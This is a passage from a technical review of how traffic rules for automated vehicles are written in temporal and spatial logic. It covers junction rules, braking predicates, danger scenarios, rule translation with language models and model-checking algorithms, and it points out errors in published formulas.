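| 170 | Do not enter until there is a safe gap | □(watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter)) |
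| 171 | Stop at a stop sign, then wait for a safe gap | stop-sign → □(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter))) |
| 172 | Give way at a broken white line or a "Give Way" sign | □((on-road ∧ enter) ∧ ((line ∨ sign) → give-way)) |

Read literally, none of them expresses its rule.

The formula for Rule 170 restricts the car only when there is a gap. A car that enters without a gap satisfies the formula because the "if" part is false. If there is a gap and a pedestrian steps out before the car has entered, the formula is false even if the car waits. A second formula requires the car to give way while a road user is crossing, but it does not cover a vehicle about to arrive. To prohibit entering without a gap or while someone is crossing, the implication must go the other way: □(enter → gap ∧ ¬crossing).

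The formula for Rule 171 allows a car that finds a lasting gap on arrival to drive past the stop sign without stopping, because an "until" is true at once if its right side is already true. Adding ¬enter W stop, where W is the weak "until" from the platooning rules, forbids the car from entering before it has stopped. The "always" is also too strong, because it requires the car to enter again after it has passed the junction.

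Schwammberger and Vaz Alves's formula for Rule 172 has "and" after *enter* in both the preprint and the published version, so the car would have to be entering a junction at every step. Their explanation in words uses "when … then", which suggests that the "and" should be "if … then".

### Rule 170 in space

The spatial version replaces the proposition *gap* with a definition. A safe gap for E is a free stretch at least as long as E, and a safe gap on the junction ahead is such a stretch at the start of the crossing:

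sg(E) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E

sg_I(E) ≡ ⟨(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ cs)⟩

Schwammberger and Vaz Alves divide Rule 170 into four parts, all of which must hold.

| Part of Rule 170 | Spatial condition |
|---|---|
| Watch out for road users | No car c satisfies pc(c) |
| Give way to pedestrians who have started to cross | Brake if pa(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_p) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩ |
| Look all around before emerging | ⟨(re(E) ∧ cs) ⌢ (¬cs ∧ sg(E))⟩, no potential collision, and not pa(E) |
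| Do not cross or join a road until there is a safe gap | sg_I(E) before entering, and the gap in the third part before leaving |

The atom *ob* stands for a static object, which is a point on a lane. A pedestrian counts as a static object on every lane of the road while she is crossing or wants to cross. The car therefore also gives way to pedestrians who are still waiting. This went beyond the wording of the rule in 2021, but drivers should do it under the Highway Code as revised in January 2022.

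Suppose E is 5 m long and has stopped just before the junction. Its path crosses three segments, c3, c2 and c1, in that order. Each is 4 m long, and a cyclist is on c1. The gap condition sg_I(E) is true because it requires only the first 5 m of the crossing to be free, which is c3 and one metre of c2. This ensures that E has room to enter the junction but not that it can leave, so pc is needed to detect the cyclist.

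As defined, pc misses the cyclist. To distinguish automated vehicles from other road users, Schwammberger and Vaz Alves restrict the atom *re* to automated vehicles and introduce *ru* for the space that everyone else occupies. The check still tests only *re* and *cl*, so it is false for a cyclist who has not claimed anything, and E may enter. The paper states that the check covers non-autonomous road users too. For that, it needs a third alternative:

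pc(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c) ∨ ru(c))⟩

The pedestrian check misses pedestrians who are already within E's braking distance. It requires free road between E's reservation and the pedestrian, and the reservation includes the braking distance, which is about 6 m at 10 m/s with braking at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 4 m ahead, there is no free road between them and the reservation, so pa(E) is false. The accompanying controller brakes when pa(E) becomes true and accelerates when it becomes false, so it would not brake. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves exclude this case by assuming that the car can always stop in time. Adding "or ⟨re(E) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩" to the check would cover it, because that formula is true when the pedestrian is inside the reservation.

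The check for Rule 171 is the same, except that a stop sign replaces the pedestrian. The car can move off once a pedestrian has left, but a stop sign stays in place, so the controller has to record that the car has already stopped and let it move off when there is a safe gap.

Rule 172 concerns priority. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves suggest using the priorities that rise with waiting time, with a penalty for a car at a "Give Way" sign and a bonus for cars on the main road. They expect cars on the main road always to go first. However, if priority rises by one point per second and the penalty and bonus add up to 20 points, a car that has waited at the sign for more than 20 seconds goes before one that has just arrived on the main road. If its priority can never rise that far, the car at the sign may wait forever in steady traffic, so an engineer has to choose between strict priority for the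 main road and a guaranteed turn for every car.

The German intersection rules that Maierhofer's group formalised in metric temporal logic use strict priority, meaning that the priority numbers assigned to traffic signs do not change while a vehicle waits. This is closer to traffic law, under which a long wait at a give-way line does not give a vehicle the right to go.

### Braking in the middle of a turn

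The UMLSL controller relies on claims that other cars can perceive. Haydon and colleagues instead extend RSS, which pairs conditions with responses, to junctions. In their scenario, traffic drives on the left, the lights are green in both directions, and the ego vehicle is turning right across the path of an oncoming car that is going straight. The response is for the ego vehicle to keep its speed for the response time and then brake as hard as it can until it stops.

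The collision zone is the area where the two lanes overlap, and the proof counts it as a collision if both vehicles are in the zone at the same time. Once the ego vehicle has entered the zone, the oncoming car must brake after its own response time. Until then it may accelerate, brake or keep its speed. The model covers these possibilities by tracking the fastest and slowest versions of the oncoming car, and it treats the zone as occupied from when the fastest could arrive until the slowest has left.

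Six small automata describe the position, speed and timer of each vehicle. Combined, they produce the cases of the proof, which differ in the order of events: who enters the zone first, who is already braking, and who has stopped. An algorithm works backwards through the cases:

1. It assigns "false" to every case in which both vehicles are in the zone.
2. It assigns "true" to the remaining final cases, in which one vehicle has left the zone or both have stopped.
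3. For every earlier case, it takes each event that could come next and computes when that event comes first and leads to a case whose condition is true. It joins the results with "or".
4. The condition it reaches for the starting case is the RSS condition.

This took a couple of minutes, with the help of some simple facts the researchers supplied, such as that the ego vehicle's speed is never negative.

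A rough calculation with the constants from their experiment (braking at 5 m/s², acceleration of at most 2 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 seconds) illustrates such a condition. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 12 m/s and the ego vehicle is 10 m from the zone. It needs 18 m to stop, so it enters the zone after about 0.9 seconds and stops 8 m past the start of the zone. Suppose this is not far enough to clear the zone.

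| Oncoming car | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least 37 m before the zone | Safe, as it can react and stop even if it was accelerating |
| Less than 9 m from having left the zone | Safe, as it is gone before the ego vehicle enters, even if it brakes |
| Anywhere in between | A collision is possible |

When one car follows another, a larger gap is never less safe. At a junction, however, an oncoming car can be safe at one distance and unsafe at a greater one, so no single minimum distance can replace the condition. If the ego vehicle were more than 18 m from the zone, it would stop in time and the oncoming car would not matter.

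A safe condition is useless if it forbids almost everything. To test for this, Haydon and colleagues ran 23,328 simulations, pairing each of 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds with eight constant accelerations of the oncoming car.

| | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| A collision in at least one of the eight runs | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any run | 2,296 | 62 |

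The condition therefore accepted about 97% of the starting situations that produced no collision. Some of the 62 it rejected may still be dangerous, because the simulations included only constant accelerations before the oncoming car reacted, while a real driver can accelerate and then brake. Others may be safe with a different response, such as accelerating to leave the junction. Haydon and colleagues propose a catalogue of responses, each with its own condition, from which a car could choose one whose condition is true.

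An earlier proof by Sarah Loos and André Platzer, *Safe Intersections* (2011), covers two cars and a traffic light at a two-lane intersection. They used a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and proved that the cars never collide or run a red light. In their proof, the light determines which car goes first, whereas Haydon's proof covers the case where both vehicles have a green light and their paths still cross.

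### Junctions with a manager

A computer at the junction can also assign the order. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, number the vehicles by priority and give vehicle j the LTL specification

φ_j = ◇g_j ∧ □c_j ∧ □¬(d_{j,1} ∨ … ∨ d_{j,j−1})

The vehicle must eventually reach its exit (g_j), always obey the traffic rules (c_j), and never be in a position where it could collide with a vehicle of higher priority (d). The last condition ranges only over higher-priority vehicles, so vehicle 3 has to avoid vehicles 1 and 2, and vehicle 1 does not have to avoid any. This is enough to keep all the vehicles apart, because in every pair the lower-priority vehicle has to avoid the other.

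The computer uses reachability analysis to check whether a vehicle can satisfy its specification. It works backwards in time from the exit to find every combination of position, heading and speed from which the vehicle can still get there while obeying the rules. The result for vehicle 1 becomes a moving obstacle for vehicle 2, and so on.

The parts of the formula cannot simply be checked separately. A car might be able to reach its exit only by driving on and avoid another car only by waiting, so it cannot do both. Its state still belongs both to the set of states from which it can reach the exit and to the set from which it can avoid the other car, so taking their overlap would wrongly classify it as safe. The group avoids this error by recomputing the vehicle's set with the obstacles included, for the time up to the last possible encounter.

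In a simulation of three vehicles at a T-junction, the calculations that the computer could do in advance took 13 to 16 seconds per vehicle. Those that depended on the other vehicles took another 7 to 8 seconds, which is acceptable only if the vehicles announce themselves early. The vehicles were model-sized, with a top speed of 1 m/s. A minimum speed of 0.4 m/s kept them from stopping and blocking the road. It also meant that a vehicle could not stop as a fallback, so it must not enter the junction unless it can satisfy its formula.

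A vehicle that reserves every safe way through the junction, including very slow ones, blocks the junction for vehicles behind it. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*, therefore narrow the reservation. A vehicle announces when and where it will enter and where it wants to leave, and the computer picks the earliest exit window of a chosen length. The vehicle then receives a corridor through space and time, with acceleration limits that keep it inside that corridor. A shorter exit window leaves more room for other vehicles, but if the window is too short, the vehicle may have no way to meet it.

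Reserving a corridor took between 1.2 and 2.6 seconds per vehicle at a simulated four-way junction with priority by order of arrival and exit windows of two seconds. Computing the acceleration limits took less than 2 milliseconds on average. The guarantee depends on every vehicle staying in its corridor, so it does not cover a human driver who ignores the limits or a cyclist who has not reserved a corridor.

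### When everyone has to yield

Under § 8 StVO, the vehicle from the right has priority at a junction without signs. Suppose four cars going straight arrive from four directions at the same time. Each has a car on its right, so each has to yield. As a formula, the rule is roughly

□(waiting(a) ∧ waiting(b) ∧ right-of(b, a) → next ¬enter(a))

If all four cars wait forever, this formula is true at every step and no collision occurs, so a specification that contains only safety properties allows the deadlock. Adding the liveness property "eventually some car enters" exposes the deadlock, because no trace from this situation can satisfy both formulas, but the cars still have no lawful move.

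A rule that breaks the circle is missing. The priority numbers in the German rules and the order of arrival in the managed junction cannot cause this problem, because "has a lower number than" can never form a circle. But when all four numbers are equal, priority depends on "is to the right of", which can form one. Human drivers can break the circle under § 11(3) StVO, which obliges a driver with priority to give it up if the traffic situation requires it. Others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with that driver. A formula would need a predicate for such an agreement, and the cars would need a way to reach one.

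Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, formalise a junction with stop signs on all sides and include tie-breakers. Vehicle a, standing at its stop sign, must still be standing in the next state if any of these conditions is true for another vehicle b at the same junction:

- b is moving through the junction.
- b is also waiting at its sign and has waited longer.
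- b has waited equally long, and its entry has a higher fixed priority.

When four cars arrive simultaneously, the third condition holds back every car except the one at the highest-ranked entry. This works only if the ranking covers every pair of entries. Bozga and Sifakis require only a partial order, which may leave two entries unranked relative to each other. Two cars that stopped at those entries at the same time would then both be free to go. The waiting times must also be consistent across vehicles. In this design a central computer tracks them, but if each car used its own clock, two cars could each calculate that they had waited longer than the other.

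The first condition, as printed, applies only while b's speed is above zero. If b has to stop in the middle of the junction because of a queue beyond it, none of the three conditions prevents a from entering. Bozga and Sifakis's argument about blocked junctions, however, assumes that a stationary vehicle inside keeps others out. The condition should instead require that b is inside the junction and not at a stop sign. If the speed requirement were simply deleted, two cars waiting at their stop signs would block each other.

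Even good tie-breakers at each junction do not keep a whole network moving. Bozga and Sifakis point out that the vehicles in a full roundabout can block one another while obeying every rule. For a closed route γ through several junctions, they define a capacity, which is one less than the number of vehicles that could block it:

w(γ) = (number of junctions) + Σ ⌊length of stretch / f_min⌋ − 1

The sum covers the stretches of road between the junctions, and f_min is the road length a vehicle needs to start moving. A ring with four junctions and four stretches of 20 m, with f_min = 8 m, is blocked by 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 vehicles, so its capacity is 11. If the central computer keeps every such route within its capacity, at least one vehicle can always move.

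That is still a weak form of progress, because the vehicle that moves could always be a different one from the car that has been waiting for ten minutes. The stronger requirement applies to each vehicle c:

□(waiting(c) → eventually enter(c))

At an all-way stop, the waiting-time rule helps satisfy the formula because a newly arrived car has always waited less time than the cars already there. At a give-way sign, the formula is false if the main road never has a gap, so the engineer must either assume that gaps occur or let priority change with time.

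## From the words of traffic law to predicates

Under § 4(1) StVO, a driver with another vehicle behind must not brake hard without a compelling reason. A program can check this rule only after someone has decided what counts as hard braking and which reasons are compelling. Maierhofer and colleagues divide that work into four steps, and their braking rule, R_G2, shows what each step contributes and where mistakes can occur.

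### One rule in four steps

| Step | Result for R_G2 |
|---|---|
| Extract the rule from legal sources | § 4(1) StVO, Article 17(1) of the Vienna Convention and a legal commentary |
| Restate it in ordinary language | No abrupt braking without reason, with three cases in which braking is acceptable |
| Define the predicates | *unnecessary braking*, built from acceleration, lane, order and safe distance |
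| Write the formula | □ ¬*unnecessary braking*(ego) |

The German sentence applies to a driver who has someone behind, whereas Article 17(1) of the Convention applies to every driver and allows abrupt braking only for safety. R_G2 follows the Convention in covering every driver, since it does not refer to a vehicle behind.

According to the restatement, which lawyers can check, braking is acceptable in three cases:

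- No vehicle is ahead, and the ego vehicle's deceleration stays within a threshold.
- There is an obstacle ahead, and the ego vehicle does not brake much harder than the obstacle does.
- The ego vehicle is already closer than the safe distance to a vehicle ahead in its lane.

All other braking is unnecessary. The law gives no threshold, so the group chose 2 m/s², a quarter of the deceleration a car with good brakes can reach on a dry road.

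The finished formula is "always, no unnecessary braking", so almost all of the rule's content is in the predicate. The group defines that predicate in the third step, after the version that lawyers can read.

### What the printed definition forbids

With *ahead*(o) for "vehicle o is in front of the ego vehicle and in its lane", and *a* for acceleration in m/s², the paper defines *unnecessary braking* as

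a(ego) < 0 ⇒ [¬∃o: ahead(o) ∧ a(ego) < −2] ∨ [∃o: ahead(o) ∧ safe distance(ego, o) ∧ a(ego) − a(o) < −2]

In this paper too, "p ⇒ q" means "not p, or q", so the definition of unnecessary braking is true whenever the ego vehicle is not braking. A car cruising at a steady speed on an empty road therefore counts as braking unnecessarily. The definition should use "and" instead of the arrow.

A second error remains after that correction. The threshold in the first bracket is inside "there is no vehicle such that", so the bracket is true whenever the ego vehicle brakes gently, because then no vehicle can meet all the conditions. The threshold should be outside, so that the bracket requires both that no vehicle is ahead and that the ego vehicle brakes harder than 2 m/s². The table shows whether each version counts the braking as unnecessary. In the cases with a car ahead, the gap is safe.

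| Situation | As printed | With "and" | With "and" and the threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady speed, empty road | yes | no | no |
| Braking at 0.5 m/s², empty road | yes | yes | no |
| Braking at 0.5 m/s² behind a car at steady speed | yes | yes | no |
| Braking at 5 m/s², empty road | yes | yes | yes |
| Braking at 5 m/s² behind a car at steady speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Braking at 5 m/s² behind a car that brakes equally hard | no | no | no |

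Only the last row complies with the printed rule. To comply for a whole drive, a car would have to brake harder than 2 m/s² behind another vehicle at every step, so the printed rule against abrupt braking in effect requires it. Maierhofer's group reports that about 95% of the recorded drivers complied, so its program must have used a different definition.

Later work has kept using the rule set. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) refers readers to earlier papers for the definitions. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) lists a predicate called "brakes abruptly", whose name suggests that someone has since separated how hard a car brakes from whether it has a reason to brake. Maierhofer's group promised to keep an updated version of the rules online, which would be a better starting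 point for an engineer than the printed one.

Even the repaired definition gives the wrong result for some ordinary driving. Any vehicle ahead can satisfy its second bracket, not only the nearest. Suppose the car directly ahead brakes at 6 m/s² for a deer and the ego vehicle does the same, while a lorry 150 m further on keeps its speed. The ego vehicle has a safe distance to the lorry and brakes much harder than the lorry, so its braking counts as unnecessary. Braking for a deer directly in front of the ego vehicle also counts as unnecessary, because the predicate covers only vehicles, although the restatement uses the word "obstacle".

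The repaired rule can also conflict with R_G1, the rule on safe distance. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 225 m to stop. If the end of a stationary queue comes into view 200 m ahead, the driver can either brake harder at once, which violates R_G2 because the gap is still safe, or brake gently until the gap is no longer safe, which violates R_G1.

### Where the wording causes trouble

Some legal terms, such as "generally" in § 4(1), are too vague to define by listing cases. The word exempts convoys and an open-ended set of other situations from the safe distance. Westhofen and colleagues, in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues, handle it by writing the rule twice. One version uses a necessary condition for "generally" to apply, for example that neither vehicle belongs to a convoy. If that condition fails, the driver has certainly not broken the rule. The other version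 uses a sufficient condition. If it holds and the gap is too short, the driver has certainly broken the rule. The program leaves the cases in between for a person to decide.

Other terms are clear enough but lack a number. The law does not specify how many cars make traffic dense enough for passing on the right. Esterle and colleagues require eight vehicles within 20 m, while Maierhofer's group requires three vehicles ahead at no more than 60 km/h, so the same manoeuvre can be legal under one definition and illegal under the other. Suppose traffic on a two-lane motorway is moving at 50 km/h with gaps of 25 m, and a car doing 60 km/h in the right lane passes one in the left. This is legal under Maierhofer's definition, because the left lane counts as a queue, but illegal under Esterle's, because the traffic is far from dense enough. An earlier paper from Esterle's group, *From Specifications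 to Behavior* (2019), avoids choosing a threshold by assuming that another part of the car's software supplies a signal called CONGESTED.

Recorded driving can supply numbers missing from traffic law. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor by Yu and colleagues that uses hundreds of lane changes to determine how far a car can stray sideways before it interferes with others. They also cite McLachlan and colleagues, who allow 5% above the speed limit to match how the police enforce it. Basing limits on common practice works where most drivers behave acceptably. But more than a third of the drivers that Maierhofer's group checked followed too closely even by lenient standards, so a safe distance set this way would make some tailgating lawful.

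An exception can be so broad that the rule almost never applies. Drivers may use the middle of three lanes if there is a vehicle in the right lane "even if only now and then", but the law does not specify how far ahead that vehicle may be. If a program checks two kilometres ahead on a busy motorway, it will nearly always find one, so the duty to keep right will almost never apply. If it checks only 100 m ahead, the car will weave between lorries. Esterle and colleagues conclude that the exception introduces a new rule, to stay out of the leftmost lane, and they leave the formulas for choosing a lane to future work.

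Exceptions can also go wrong through a missing pair of brackets. Esterle's ban on passing on the right has an exception for built-up areas other than motorways, which becomes the condition

(¬built-up ∨ motorway)

Without these brackets, "or on a motorway" would be a sufficient condition by itself, and the ban would apply on every motorway, even in an acceleration lane. Manas and Paschke, whose approach the 2025 survey describes, keep exceptions in separate layers above the basic rule. A monitor can then report that a car crossed a solid line but was allowed to, because it was carefully passing a stalled vehicle.

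Court decisions add meaning that is not apparent from the text of the law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) lists twenty rules from German court decisions on a single road marking, the solid white line. A driver must not cross it to turn left, but may cross it where it marks the edge of the carriageway. Properly stowed cargo may overhang the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A pedestrian crossing a road with such a line may trust that nothing is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. A predicate "crosses a solid line" must therefore take into account what the line separates and which part of the vehicle is over it.

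Courts have weakened the zipper merge rule without removing it. Where a lane ends, § 7(4) StVO requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one by one. According to Esterle and colleagues, courts do not allow a driver in the ending lane to force a way in, and after an accident they often divide the blame. The duty to make room therefore gives the merging driver no right to enter. Esterle's formula does not capture this distinction because it requires that, after the merging point, the car that was directly ahead of the ego vehicle is no longer directly ahead. An ego vehicle that leaves a gap violates the formula if the other driver does not use it. The zipper merge rule also contradicts § 18(3), which gives the main carriageway priority on motorways, and the StVO does not specify which prevails.

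Finally, laws differ between countries. Manas (2023) names these differences as an obstacle for automated driving, and the later survey gives the example of turning right at a red light, which most US states allow and some countries forbid. Esterle's group took its minimum speed advantage for overtaking, 10 km/h, from a German court and also applied it to recordings from China. Drivers there broke the rule much more often, and the researchers note that different regulations could be the reason.

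Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that traffic rules, which most cars' software scatters implicitly over many components, should be stored explicitly in one central place. This would make it easier to exchange one country's rules for another's or to update them after a court decision. The new rules would still need their own predicates. For instance, the zipper merge is not in the Vienna Convention.

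### Whether precision is an improvement

Imprecise wording helps courts when evidence is missing. If the law required a gap of exactly 30 m and the only witness remembered "very close", a court could rarely convict. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that this reason does not apply to automated vehicles, which record the traffic around them, so a precise rule makes sense. They add that strict compliance need not slow traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people.

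The reply deals with missing evidence, but courts also use vague terms to judge situations that nobody foresaw. As Zin and colleagues point out, drafters deliberately choose phrases such as "reasonable distance" to fit many contexts. Even if a recording establishes that a car braked at 5 m/s² with 54 m of free road ahead, a court still has to decide whether a plastic bag that looked like an animal was a compelling reason to brake.

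Courts and manufacturers also differ in when they must decide. A court rules on a single case after the event, whereas a manufacturer has to choose a number before the car is sold. The law can stay vague while the manufacturer picks a number strict enough that any court would accept it, much as Westhofen's first version accepts only behaviour that certainly complies. The car will then sometimes drive more cautiously than the law requires. Extra caution is not always possible, however. In the example of the stationary queue, stricter limits on braking and on distance make the conflict worse.

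### Building "danger" from reusable parts

Engineers also formalise texts that describe dangerous situations instead of duties. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, lists scenarios for testing automated vehicles. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) expresses the standard's motorway traffic scenarios in STL. There are 24, one for each combination of three road sections (main road, merging zone, exit zone), two behaviours of the ego vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, approaching fast from behind, driving slowly ahead).

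Every formula follows one template:

scenario = *initially safe* ∧ *road section* ∧ *starting positions* ∧ *ego behaviour* ∧ *other vehicle's behaviour*

For a slow vehicle ahead, the last two parts require that both vehicles keep their lanes, and the other stays slower, until there is danger. "Danger" has the same definition in all 24 scenarios, so the group had to get it right only once:

danger = □[0, m] (*too close lengthwise* ∧ *too close sideways*)

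The time m sets how long the condition must last. Both distances come from RSS, which defines a safe sideways distance as well as a safe following distance. With the group's parameters, two cars at 100 km/h need a gap of about 48 m, close to the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Two cars that do not drift sideways need about 1.1 m of sideways clearance. The "and" is essential because cars that are too close in only one direction are not in danger. A car alongside in the next lane, 2 m away, is too close only lengthwise, and one 60 m ahead in the same lane is too close only sideways. "Initially safe" requires that the same two conditions do not hold together for a set time at the start.

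The printed definitions contain an error here too. They give the speed along the road as v sin θ and the sideways speed as v cos θ, where θ is the vehicle's angle to the road. For a car driving straight ahead, θ = 0, so all its speed would count as sideways. Two such cars at 30 m/s would need about 600 m of sideways clearance but less than 2 m lengthwise. Exchanging sine and cosine corrects this.

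The group found two earlier mistakes itself. Its first danger condition was too loose. STL Debugger, a tool that generates traces satisfying a given formula, produced one in which the vehicles were too far apart to affect each other. The template originally lacked "initially safe", so most formulas were trivially true of recordings that began in danger.

Reimann and colleagues then tested the seven two-vehicle scenarios for main roads on German motorway recordings. In 32,398 pairs of cars, a safe period was followed by a dangerous one. Under a strict reading of the standard, 74.2% of these pairs matched at least one scenario. The share rose to 93.5% when "deceleration" also covered a vehicle that was slowing down but still faster than the ego vehicle, and "acceleration" was widened in the same way. Relaxing the conditions on the vehicles' positions raised it to 96.1%.

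These figures measure coverage and don't test whether the definition of danger is right. The reported precision of 100% holds by construction, because every scenario formula includes the condition that selected the pairs. A single formula requiring only "first safe, then dangerous" would score 100% on both measures without describing any scenario. The relaxed versions can therefore only improve the score, even if they match events that an expert would not call a deceleration scenario.

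The number of cut-ins found depends heavily on the definition. In the same set of recordings, one earlier study found 144 dangerous cut-ins when it required less than four seconds to a collision, and 7,219 when it required less than two seconds of following time. Another study, with no danger condition but stricter limits on the movement, found 1,017. Reimann's strict definition gave 4,091, and the relaxed one, which also counts cars that enter the lane behind the ego vehicle, gave 9,364.

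### Rules translated by language models

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes years, so researchers have tried using language models for the task. An early example is TR2MTL (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024). According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), TR2MTL used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to translate rules from sources such as the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. The models worked through each rule step by step, with a person in the loop. Zin and colleagues describe TR2MTL's accuracy on a curated set of traffic rules as strong.

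Zin's own study, from September 2026, used GPT-4.1 to translate the twenty rules about solid lines into Prolog, a language in which programs are written as logical rules. The researchers compared three ways of giving the model the task. They checked each result by hand and counted it as correct if the program ran and was faithful to the original rule.

| Form of the rule | Help in the prompt | Correct |
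|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in a simplified, more regular English | 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Original wording | 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Original wording | Instructions for four stages, no examples | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the four stages, the model identifies who must or must not do what and under which conditions, describes the scene in words, maps the description to predicates and writes the output in a fixed format. The description supplies facts that the rule leaves unstated, such as that a solid line can separate opposing traffic. With the four stages, the model got four rules right that it had got wrong with the plain prompt for the original wording, and got one wrong that it had got right. If the stages made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur in three out of eight such comparisons, so the study gives only weak evidence that they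 help. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since.

Zin's group reports that GPT-4.1 translated phrases about keeping a safe distance into predicates such as *safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)* without specifying what distance is safe. In Rizaldi's terms, the model codified the rule but did not concretise it. Better models will not remove this problem, because the number is not in the text and a model can only invent one or take it from a court decision, a standard or an engineer. The group also found that "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, because the target language, Prolog, has no operators for time.

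Other recent work gives the models related tasks. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, they draft descriptions of dangerous test scenarios. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives the requirements that traffic law imposes in a particular scenario. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a system by Cai and colleagues in which a model reads the relevant law during the drive and advises the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. Manas and colleagues warn that such a model may invent rules or misread exceptions. They describe a safer alternative, in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted form of English that a program converts to logic in a fixed way. The experts can still write a rule incorrectly, but the conversion adds no errors.

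### Well-formed and wrong

A program can check whether a formula is well-formed, meaning that its symbols fit together by the rules of the language. Some translation systems restrict a language model to output that obeys the grammar. But the grammar accepts "and" wherever it accepts "or" or "implies", so the check cannot detect a wrong choice among them. One of Zin's rules concerns lanes for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left". With the plain prompt, the model wrote *and* where the rule says "or", which produced valid Prolog for a different rule.

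One of the translations that Zin's group rated among the best has a subtler problem. It forbids a driver to overtake by using the oncoming lane beyond a solid line, but only if the driver is driving in the original lane. If a monitor updates its facts as the car moves, this condition becomes false once the car is completely in the oncoming lane. The prohibition then lapses while the car is still doing what the rule forbids. The program can therefore judge a plan before the manoeuvre begins, but it doesn't work for a car in the middle of one.

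The word "always" can also misstate a duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, point out that in temporal logic "always p" implies that p is true now, whereas a driver who ought to do something may fail to do it. This is harmless in a monitor, which only tests whether the formula is true, but it matters when a proof assumes the formula. If a proof assumes that no car ever brakes unnecessarily, a further rule about what a driver must do after braking unnecessarily holds vacuously. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use a logic with a separate operator for "ought". When they expressed part of RSS in this logic, they derived that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, which they consider undesirable.

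Lawyers check the restatement and the grammar check covers only the symbols, so errors in the predicates need a separate test. One method is to run the formula on short traces where the correct verdict is obvious. A single trace of a car at steady speed on an empty road would have exposed the error in R_G2. STL Debugger can also compare two versions of a formula by generating a trace that satisfies the old version but not the new one. A lawyer can then judge that trace without reading any logic.

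Recordings of real traffic also help. Esterle and colleagues used them to find errors in their predicates, and note that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean that the formula is wrong. This check catches formulas that classify ordinary driving as a violation. A formula that is too lenient produces few violations, which can be mistaken for lawful driving, so an engineer also needs traces of known offences and has to confirm that the formula is false for each one.

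## Searching every case: model checkers, proofs and their limits

A few hand-made traces can expose a wrong predicate, but they cover only the situations someone thought of. A model checker generates the traces itself. Tulcan and colleagues' model checker for HSTL offers three algorithms, which differ in how many traces they generate before testing them.

### Generating the traces

The baseline algorithm lists every possible state by placing each vehicle in every cell and each proposition, such as "hazard", on every set of cells. It then builds every sequence of these states, up to the maximum length the user sets, and evaluates the formula on each one.

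Two vehicles on a 3 by 3 grid have 9 × 9 = 81 states if there are no propositions. Any state can follow any other, so there are 81² traces of two states and 81³ of three. Up to three states, that makes 81 + 6,561 + 531,441 = 538,083 traces. For m vehicles on a grid of w × h cells and a maximum length of n, the number is

Σ (w × h)^(mk), for k from 1 to n

In nearly all of these traces, the vehicles jump around the grid in ways that no car could.

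The "optimized" algorithm accepts global assumptions, conditions that must hold in every state, and discards states that break any of them before it builds traces. The overtaking test uses a grid with four rows and two lanes, and assumes that B always stays in the right lane. This assumption reduces the number of states from 64 to 32, and the number of four-state traces from 16.8 million to about one million.

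The "motion" algorithm also uses assumptions about how vehicles move. It starts from each permitted initial state and extends the trace one state at a time:

1. For each vehicle, it lists the possible next cells. A static vehicle keeps its cell, and a vehicle with fixed motion has one cell for each permitted move that stays on the grid. If an assumption ties a vehicle to another one, such as "directly behind B", its cell follows from B's. Any other vehicle may go anywhere.
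2. It combines these cells into states and discards those that break a global assumption.
3. It adds each remaining state to the trace and repeats the process until the trace has its maximum length.
4. It evaluates the whole formula on every trace it has built, including the shorter ones.

If each vehicle on the 3 by 3 grid may only stay put or advance one row, it has at most two possible next cells instead of nine.

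| Length of trace | Vehicles can go anywhere | Stay put or advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state | 81 | 81 |
| 2 states | 6,561 | 225 |
| 3 states | 531,441 | 576 |
| Total | 538,083 | 882 |

Tulcan and colleagues prove an upper bound, which here is 81 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 1,701. The actual number is lower because a vehicle in the front row cannot advance.

The saving is smaller when a vehicle's move depends on another vehicle. In "safe follow", the ego vehicle's rule depends on B's position and so doesn't give a fixed list of moves. The algorithm as described therefore has to try every cell for the ego vehicle and then test the rule. On a lane of 18 rows, this leaves at most 408,240 traces of up to three states, compared with 34 million for the baseline.

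### Evaluating one trace

The checker evaluates a formula part by part and stores each result to avoid computing it twice. It repeats the evaluation with every cell as the viewpoint and keeps the trace if the formula is true from at least one of them. An engineer who writes *Front B* without the prefix "at ego" will therefore get every trace in which B does not start in the rearmost row.

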